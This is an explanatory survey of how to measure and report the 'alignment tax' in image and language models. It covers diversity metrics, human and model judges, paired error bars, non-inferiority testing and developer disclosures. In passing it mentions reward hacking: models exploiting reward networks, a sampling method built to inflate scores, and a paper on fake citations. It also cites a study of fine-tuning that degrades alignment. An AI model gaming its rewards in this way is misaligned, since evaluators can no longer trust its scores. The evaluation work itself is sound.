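Two smaller studies report a correlation of 1.0 between an automatic score and human judgement. *Resolving the Identity Crisis in Text-to-Image Generation* (Borse, Farhadzadeh and colleagues, 2025) introduces DISCO, which uses reinforcement learning to stop image models from giving several people in a picture the same face. The researchers showed 25 participants 22 pairs of images, one from FLUX and one from its DISCO-trained version, and asked which image in each pair had less similar faces. Their score, which checks an image for duplicate faces, had a correlation of 1.0 with the answers, while the average similarity between faces had a correlation of 0.91.

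All the images came from two models, and in the main benchmark 98.6% of DISCO's images had no duplicate faces, compared with 48.2% of FLUX's. If participants always chose the DISCO image, anything else that separated the two models, even brightness, would also correlate perfectly with their choices. The study is reasonable evidence that people can see DISCO's effect, but it doesn't show that the score could rank more similar models.

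The participants also judged variety within an image, which can improve while variety across images does not. When Borse and colleagues trained a related model, FLUX-Krea, with a reward only for different faces within each image, the share of images without duplicate faces rose from 45.8% to 78.6%, but the number of distinct faces across the whole test set stayed at about 51% of the number of people requested. Faces were now repeated across separate images, so a person looking at one image at a time would not notice the duplicates.

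The other study, *RA-ClipScore* (Lu, Kucherenko and colleagues, 2026), did show participants sets of images. The 29 unpaid participants saw nine training photographs of an object and nine images from each of two models, and chose the model whose images better matched the diversity of the photographs. The study covered 20 objects and three models.

| Score | Correlation with human choices |
|---|---|
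| R-SaD | 1.00 |
| Density | 0.70 |
| RA-CLIPScore | 0.60 |
| FID | 0.50 |
| Recall | 0.29 |
| Coverage | 0.29 |

R-SaD, not RA-CLIPScore, achieved the perfect result. R-SaD is a companion score that compares where objects appear in generated and real images. Lu and colleagues also used it to choose the comparisons, which gave it an advantage over the other scores. They selected objects with a clear positional bias and paired a model that R-SaD rated badly with one that it rated better.

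Each object then contributed one majority vote, although agreement among the raters was only 72.9%. A score that matches people 86% of the time would still match all 20 votes in about one study out of 20. If each side won about half the votes, the gap between FID and recall is two objects.

Correlations computed over whole models can mislead even more. With two models, any two measures have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 unless one of them gives both models the same value. With three, two unrelated rankings agree completely one time in six. The 65% from the larger study is a much better guide to how often the score will be right than a correlation of 1.0 from so few models, even though it looks less impressive.

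### Do people find language models' answers alike?

The best-known claim that language models write similar text comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The team sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended requests from each of 25 language models. In 79% of cases, the average embedding similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. The team left open whether the cause was alignment, the original training data or something else.

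The study's 31,250 human annotations measure how good the answers are, not how alike they are. For 50 of the requests, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people chose the better answer in each of 10 pairs. The evidence that the answers are alike comes from embeddings and examples of shared phrases.

The annotations help show why variety matters. People often disagreed about which answer was better, and when tastes differ, several different answers serve more people than one answer repeated. Scores from reward models and AI judges also correlated less with the average human rating among answers of similar quality. Part of that drop is unavoidable, because correlations fall when ratings vary less. But if a reward model scores one of two equally good answers higher, training can amplify the difference and make the other answer rare.

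Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a suitable comparison. Pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. The pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after this correction.

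We lack a measurement of how varied people's own answers are. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This could be a collapse in variety, or it could match what people would write, since the comparison goes back at least to Heraclitus. The team ran a small crowdsourced pilot to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions and did not use them as a baseline. Studies that collect a human baseline now need to verify that people wrote the answers.

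### Diversity lost across users

Even a study of sets of outputs from one model can miss the effect on a population. Suppose 100 people each ask a model for one story idea, and the model usually suggests one of the same five. Each person may end up with a better story than they would have written alone. But about 20 people will be writing from each idea, and they won't notice because they don't see each other's stories.

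Researchers have studied this by comparing work from many people. Jiang and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in *Science Advances*, which found that generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content. They also cite work by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski on homogenisation in brainstorming, and a large experiment by Ashkinaze and colleagues on how AI ideas affect the diversity of human ideas.

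Comparing people who use a model with people who work alone measures the effect of using the model, not of aligning it, because any shared source of ideas, including a base model, could make a group's work more alike. To isolate the effect of alignment, researchers would randomly assign people to write with the base model, the aligned model or no model, and then compare the diversity of the three collections of writing. They would have to compare whole collections because satisfaction ratings from individual users, like preference studies, can't show whether different users' texts have become more alike.

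### Who the raters are, and what they cost

How raters are chosen and instructed can change a result considerably. Otani and colleagues asked crowdworkers to rate how realistic images looked, from 1 to 5. Workers who had passed only basic age and experience checks gave Stable Diffusion images an average of 3.81 and real photographs 4.78, with an alpha of 0.11. Workers the platform had certified for good work gave 2.65 and 4.58, with an alpha of 0.53. The measured gap between generated and real images was about half as large with the less carefully screened group.

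Replacing general labels such as "good" with specific descriptions also raised agreement between raters (alpha) from 0.18 to 0.39. Yet none of the 20 papers with human evaluation in the review reported how closely raters agreed, and only four stated how many people rated each image.

Human ratings of diversity also depend on what the raters know. On Albuquerque and colleagues' test sets, people and AI judges performed similarly on nearly every attribute except architectural style, and the team suspects that judging style depends heavily on a rater's cultural background. Hired raters could therefore miss a loss of regional variety that some users would easily notice.

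Single images are cheap to rate. Otani and colleagues paid $0.05 per annotation and collected 15,000 in 30 hours, for a total of $750 before any platform fees. Comparing two sets of eight images took 32 seconds on average, so the 24,591 annotations in the larger study required about 220 hours of work, which would cost about $2,200 at $10 an hour.

Text takes much longer to judge, since two sets of sixteen 1,000-word stories contain 32,000 words and take more than two hours to read. Researchers therefore tend to use short texts or few raters. *A Universal Avoidance Method for Diverse Multi-branch Generation* (2026), for instance, used five students, who each judged six samples with five outputs per method. A study of that size can detect only large differences.

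### Language models as judges of diversity

Because human ratings of sets are expensive, some researchers have a language model rate them instead. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), GPT-4o judged which of two sets of sentences was more diverse and agreed with individual human raters 80.6% of the time. The five raters agreed only moderately with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45 (kappa, like alpha, is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement). If each set won about half the time, that kappa means two raters agreed on about 73% of pairs, so GPT-4o agreed with a typical rater at least as often as another rater did.

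Gemini 2.5 Flash was more accurate than the human raters on Albuquerque and colleagues' test sets of eight images. But those sets were designed to have clear answers, and real models often differ by much less. Accuracy on constructed sets does not always carry over to real ones. With the Vendi score, for example, the embedding that did best on the test sets had no clear advantage when the team compared actual models.

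Agreement also varies with the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) compared several automatic measures of text diversity with human judgements. Across tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.82 for embedding distance and from 0.13 to 0.73 for NoveltyBench's classifier of equivalent answers. A measure validated on jokes may therefore not work on business advice.

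A model judge is safest to use when people also rate a random sample of the comparisons it judges, taken from the base and aligned models under study. The evaluator can then report how often the judge agreed with them, separately for clear cases and close ones. If the judge agrees with them 95% of the time when one set of outputs is obviously narrower but 55% of the time otherwise, a result of "no difference" is no evidence against a moderate loss.

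## How should an alignment tax be reported?

To report an alignment tax is to claim that a model lost something because developers aligned it. To support that claim, a report has to rule out other differences between the aligned model and the one it is compared with, such as a different base model or a lower sampling temperature. It also has to show whether the loss is larger than noise and what the model gained from the training.

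| Step | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Name the base model, the aligned model and each training stage between them | Blaming a method that the developers never used |
| Fix the prompts, template, temperature and image guidance, then repeat at each model's recommended settings | Mistaking the effect of a setting for the effect of training |
| Compare two independent samples from the base model | Mistaking noise for a loss |
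| Report gains beside losses | Rejecting a model for a small loss that came with a large improvement |
| Show each task separately | Letting a gain on one task hide a loss on another |
| Plot diversity against reward at several checkpoints | Favouring a method only because its training stopped earlier |
| Give the raw scores behind every percentage | Making a small recovery look large |
| State the largest acceptable loss in advance | Treating an inconclusive test as proof of no harm |

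### Name the models and the training stages

*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a well-known 2022 web post by the pseudonymous researcher janus, wrongly attributed mode collapse in language models to RLHF. Its original title ended with "due to RLHF". The post compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with an older base model, davinci. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same answer every time. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its answers fairly evenly.

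OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on highly rated samples, not by RLHF. In a correction, janus wrote that they had discussed the model's behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months and nobody had objected. The observations were still valid, but they could no longer be used as evidence about RLHF.

A later post, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not favour 97. The base, supervised and RLHF models showed no consistent difference in entropy on four prompts that asked for random numbers. The test first used davinci as the base model, until commenters pointed out that the supervised and RLHF models both came from code-davinci-002. The original post had mostly used davinci too, so part of the difference it found may have come from pretraining.

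The later test doesn't rule out RLHF as a cause of lost variety either. It measured the entropy of a single number, and one commenter objected that a model can have many options for each word and still end every story with a wedding. The same commenter found text-davinci-003's poems much less varied than text-davinci-002's. Testing the cause requires checkpoints with a known training history, like those Kirk and colleagues trained for their study of summaries.

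Even when the checkpoints are known, the size of the tax depends on the training stage. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) compared SFT and RL on maths, starting from the same base checkpoints. On six benchmarks outside maths, SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it essentially unchanged. A single figure for post-training would therefore misstate the effect of at least one of these stages.

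### Fix the settings, then repeat at the recommended ones

A change in sampling settings can look like a loss of diversity from alignment. If outputs A to D in the earlier example are single tokens, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.7 cuts the base model's effective number from 3.60 to 3.31 without any training. Running both models at the same settings isolates the effect of training, while running each at its recommended settings shows what users will get.

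Both comparisons are necessary because identical settings can be unfair. Tongyi-MAI's model card *Z-Image* recommends 28 to 50 denoising steps for its open image model, while the faster version, Z-Image-Turbo, uses 8, and neither setting suits both models.

For image models, guidance is the setting most likely to distort the result. At each denoising step, the model predicts the noise once with the prompt and once without it. Guidance of strength w then uses

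noise without prompt + w · (noise with prompt − noise without prompt)

Metzer, Elad and colleagues (2026) prove in *Perception–Alignment Tradeoff in CFG Based Sampling* that closer agreement with the prompt always moves the images further from the model's ordinary output for that prompt, and that each further gain in agreement moves them more than the last. They write guidance strength as s = w − 1, where w is the more common guidance scale, so a value of 4 in their notation is 5 in the common one. A report should therefore give the formula along with the number.

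Stronger guidance can also raise the score that evaluators use to measure the benefit of alignment. *Guidance Matters* (2026) generated images of an astronaut riding a horse with SDXL. As the guidance scale rose from 5.5 to 20, the HPSv2 score rose from 31.45 to 32.60, even though the images had begun to deteriorate. Several other automatic scores also rose with guidance, though PickScore was an exception.

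The researchers then examined eight sampling methods, including one they had designed to raise such scores without improving the images. They calculated how much guidance each method effectively added, and compared the method with plain guidance of the same strength. Most of the methods lost much of their advantage. A similar check would help with aligned image models. An evaluator can run the base model at several guidance strengths and see whether any matches the aligned model on both reward and diversity. If one does, training has achieved little on those measures that changing the guidance strength couldn't.

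For language models, a report should also state whether the model reasoned before answering. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, studied how fine-tuning on partly harmful medical advice damages alignment itself. With reasoning on, a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 75% harmful advice behaved like one trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the model's behaviour worsened steadily as the share of harmful advice in its training rose. An evaluator who tested only the default setting, with reasoning on, would have missed this change.

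Differences in evaluation settings can also exaggerate gains. According to *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025), several headline gaps between reasoning models narrow when evaluators use the same prompt templates, dataset versions and number of samples.

### Measure the noise and show every task

Kaplan estimated the noise floor by comparing two samples from the same model, and also found that most of the noise came from the model's own variability rather than from the AI judge. Asking more questions therefore improved precision more than using a better judge would have.

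An overall score can stay level while scores on individual tasks change. In a preliminary run, Kaplan scored seven aspects of a model's behaviour and found that two clearly shifted while the overall score did not. A table of scores by task would show such changes, as well as the gains.

Alignment can bring both large gains and large losses. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) compared Llama-3-8B with its aligned version on open-ended chat requests. The base model's answers were 3.15 times as diverse, measured by the number of distinct groups of answers, while the aligned model scored 5.95 times as high for quality. Reporting only one of these figures would misleadingly make one model look clearly better.

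### Compare methods at the same reward

Diversity often falls as reward rises, so a method can appear to preserve diversity only because it trained the model less. Suppose an evaluator measures the effective number of distinct answers at several checkpoints from each of two training methods.

| Reward | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 9 | 8 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 6 (final checkpoint) |
| 0.80 | 4 (final checkpoint) | Not reached |

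Method A preserves more diversity than method B at any reward that both methods reach, even though B's final checkpoint is more diverse than A's (6 against 4). An evaluator can show this by plotting diversity against reward for every checkpoint, interpolating between checkpoints if the two methods have none at the same reward.

The report should also state the rule used to choose the final checkpoint. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) warns that choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward can be misleading, because reward may keep rising while the model's answers become nearly identical. For one RL method, the researchers instead chose a checkpoint with a high average reward from just before the spread of rewards dropped sharply.

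*RefMix* (2026) shows why papers should report the reward alongside the diversity score. During training, the original model performs the first, noisiest denoising steps of each image, and the model being trained performs the rest. With one training algorithm, this raised diversity by 71% while the reward on GenEval rose slightly, from 0.822 to 0.837, so the extra diversity did not come from weaker optimisation. Leaving the training unchanged and using the original model for the early steps when generating images can also increase diversity, but the reward is lower.

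Models with equal reward can differ in quality if one has learned to exploit its reward network. It is safer to match models on a measure not used in training, such as ratings from people who did not supply the preference data.

### How percentages mislead

DRIFT, the diversity-preserving training method discussed under recall, increased recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium by an average of 81% over five other methods, but its recall was still only 0.17. The table shows how Liu and colleagues calculated the average, using PickScore as the reward.

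| Compared with | Recall | Reward | DRIFT's relative gain in recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.069 | 0.74 | 149% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.083 | 0.74 | 107% |
| Nabla-GFlowNet | 0.090 | 0.71 | 91% |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.127 | 0.86 | 36% |
| GARDO | 0.139 | 0.85 | 24% |
| DRIFT | 0.172 | 0.91 | – |

The average gain is high because some of the other methods had a recall close to zero, so even a small improvement was a large percentage. Against GARDO, which had the highest recall of the five, the gain was 24%, or 0.03 in absolute terms. The five methods had an average recall of 0.10, so DRIFT recovered about 8% of the distance from that average to a perfect recall of 1. If two samples from the base model would score only 0.70 against each other, DRIFT recovered about 12% of the distance to that score.

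A method can also have a positive average percentage gain and still do worse than one of the methods it is compared with. With HPSv2 as the reward, DRIFT's average gain in recall was 19%, although GRPO with a KL penalty had slightly higher recall.

The paper's abstract reports diversity gains "at matched alignment", but in the table DRIFT's reward is 6% to 28% higher than the others. Since reward and diversity usually trade off, DRIFT's diversity gain would probably be larger at equal reward, though these averages aren't enough to calculate its size.

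Percentages are especially unreliable for rewards, because many reward scales have no natural zero. If two models score 1 and 6, the second scores six times as high. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the models' outputs, but it reduces that ratio to 16/11, or about 1.45. Reporting raw scores for the base model and every trained model avoids this problem.

### Compare the same questions before and after

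A change in a benchmark score is the number of questions the model has started getting right minus the number it has started getting wrong. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) recommends counting the two separately. For RL and SFT applied to base models, it reports low to moderate forgetting and moderate to large gains on maths and logic.

Suppose an aligned model answers 1,000 questions. It gets 60 wrong that the base model had right, and 50 right that the base model had wrong. The change is (50 − 60)/1,000, or −1.0 point. With L questions lost, G gained and n in total, the standard error of the change is

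√( L + G − (L − G)²/n ) / n

The standard error here is √109.9/1,000, or 1.05 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured change, from about −3.1 to +1.1 points. The true change could be anything from a loss of three points to a gain of one, so the result isn't proof of a tax.

The formula accounts for both models having answered the same questions. If the base model scored 70% and the aligned model 69%, an evaluator who treated the scores as independent would get an interval for the difference from −5.0 to +3.0 percentage points, nearly twice as wide as the paired interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends that reports include the differences between pairs of models and their paired standard errors.

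Questions are not always independent. Several may concern the same passage, or an evaluator may ask one question in six ways, as Kaplan did. Treating the six versions as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. An evaluator can correct for this by resampling whole groups of related questions or by using clustered standard errors.

On multiple-choice tests, guessing also creates apparent losses. If neither model knows the answers to 200 questions with four options each, and both guess independently, about 38 answers will change from right to wrong and about 38 from wrong to right. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* adjusts its counts for this.

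### Show that a loss is small enough

An evaluator can use a non-inferiority test to show that any loss is acceptably small. They first choose a margin, which is the largest loss they would accept. The null hypothesis is that the true loss is at least this large, rather than zero as in the usual test, and they reject it only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin.

With a margin of 2 points, the example fails, because its interval extends down to −3.1. The table compares it with three other results.

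| Questions | Lost | Gained | Change (95% interval) | Shows a loss? | Shows a loss below 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 50 | −1.0 (−3.1 to +1.1) | No | No |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20 | 0.0 (−1.2 to +1.2) | No | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0 | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | Yes | Yes |
| 10,000 | 600 | 500 | −1.0 (−1.6 to −0.4) | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows show a real tax that is within the accepted limit. The first row supports neither conclusion, and the report should say that the test was too small. A test of about 4,200 questions would raise the lower end of the interval to −2 if questions continued to change at the same rates.

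The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results. Otherwise they could choose 3.5 points for the first row and declare the model safe. Kaplan fixes bounds in advance for a related method, equivalence testing, which checks that a change is small in both directions. Non-inferiority tests suit skills, where an improvement is welcome, while equivalence tests suit properties such as answer length, where a change either way may be unwanted.

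### Correct for many metrics

If training changed nothing, an evaluator who tests 20 independent metrics at the 5% level still has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this across every comparison made, not just those a user wants to report.

One of its methods, Holm's procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With four tests, it compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05/1, and stops at the first failure. If the p-values are 0.004, 0.012, 0.03 and 0.20, the first two pass and the third fails because it is above 0.025. Holm's procedure limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%. The library also offers the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings and would accept the first three results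 here.

An evaluator who wants to show that a model stayed within the margin on every task needs no such correction, because all of the tests must pass. But a model that did stay within the margin can still fail one of them by chance. If each of 20 independent tests has a 90% chance of passing, all 20 pass only 12% of the time.

Choosing a metric because it moved also biases the result. When two of Kaplan's seven aspects shifted in the preliminary run, Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and reported only the results from the new questions. Developers who try many diversity scores could do the same with fresh prompts.

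### What developers disclose

In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 and reported the tasks on which InstructGPT did worse. More recent developer documents often use other baselines. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) uses the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking as its main baseline. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes gains over Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic compares the cybersecurity skills of Claude Mythos 5.1 with those of Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

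These comparisons help customers decide whether to upgrade, but they can't measure an alignment tax because the new and old models may differ in size, pretraining and data. If alignment left both models with equally little variety among their stories, comparing the models would show no loss.

Reports that follow a model through training are more informative. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) discloses that reasoning-mode scores on AIME24 and LiveCodeBench fell after the last two training stages. The developers suspected that training on a broader range of tasks had weakened specialised skills, and they accepted the trade-off to make the model more versatile. This comparison measures the cost of only the last two stages.

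*Rufus-Air* (2026) lists benchmark changes after each stage of its training recipe. It says that changes of 2.6 to 2.8 points on AIME aren't meaningful, because a single problem is worth more than that. However, it compares the SFT checkpoint with the public release of GLM-4.5-Air rather than the base model that training started from, so the table doesn't show what the model gained or lost from SFT.

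The model cards of the Z-Image family report diversity only as grades. *Z-Image-Turbo* rates diversity as high for the pretrained model, medium for the SFT model and low for Turbo. It rates their visual quality as medium, high and very high respectively, so it shows the gain beside the loss. Tongyi-MAI's card for Z-Image rates the same SFT model's diversity as high, presumably because it compares the model only with Turbo. Turbo was also distilled, so the grades can't show how much of the loss came from RL.

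Outsiders can measure an alignment tax better when developers release the checkpoints. *Represented but misread* (2026) follows Olmo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5 through their training stages. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) uses Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, and records the exact revision of the checkpoints so that others can test the same files. When a model is available only through a company's interface, outsiders usually have no base model to compare it with, so they can't separate an effect of alignment from other differences between models. The developers have the base model, and could publish the comparison without releasing the model itself.

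### A sample report

The models and all the numbers in this report are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Models | Heron-7B base, SFT and DPO checkpoints, with exact revisions |
| Purpose | More helpful answers; no intended change in the variety of stories |
| Settings | 500 story prompts, 16 stories each, temperature 1.0; repeated at the recommended 0.7 for the DPO model |
| Noise floor | Two base-model samples: 7.1 and 7.0 distinct plots per prompt |
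| Gain | Raters preferred the DPO model's stories to the base model's in 71% of 900 comparisons (95% interval 68% to 74%) |
| Diversity | Distinct plots per prompt: base 7.1, SFT 6.2, DPO 4.0; DPO at recommended temperature 3.4 |
| Acceptable stories only | Distinct plots in eight acceptable stories: base 5.2, DPO 3.1 |
| Equal quality | At the same human rating, the previous training method gave 3.2 distinct plots and this one gave 4.0 |
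| Skills (margin: 2 points) | Maths −1.0 (−3.1 to +1.1), inconclusive; reading 0.0 (−1.2 to +1.2), within the margin |
| Conclusion | Plots became less varied, mainly during DPO, and removing errors doesn't explain the loss; the maths test needs more questions |
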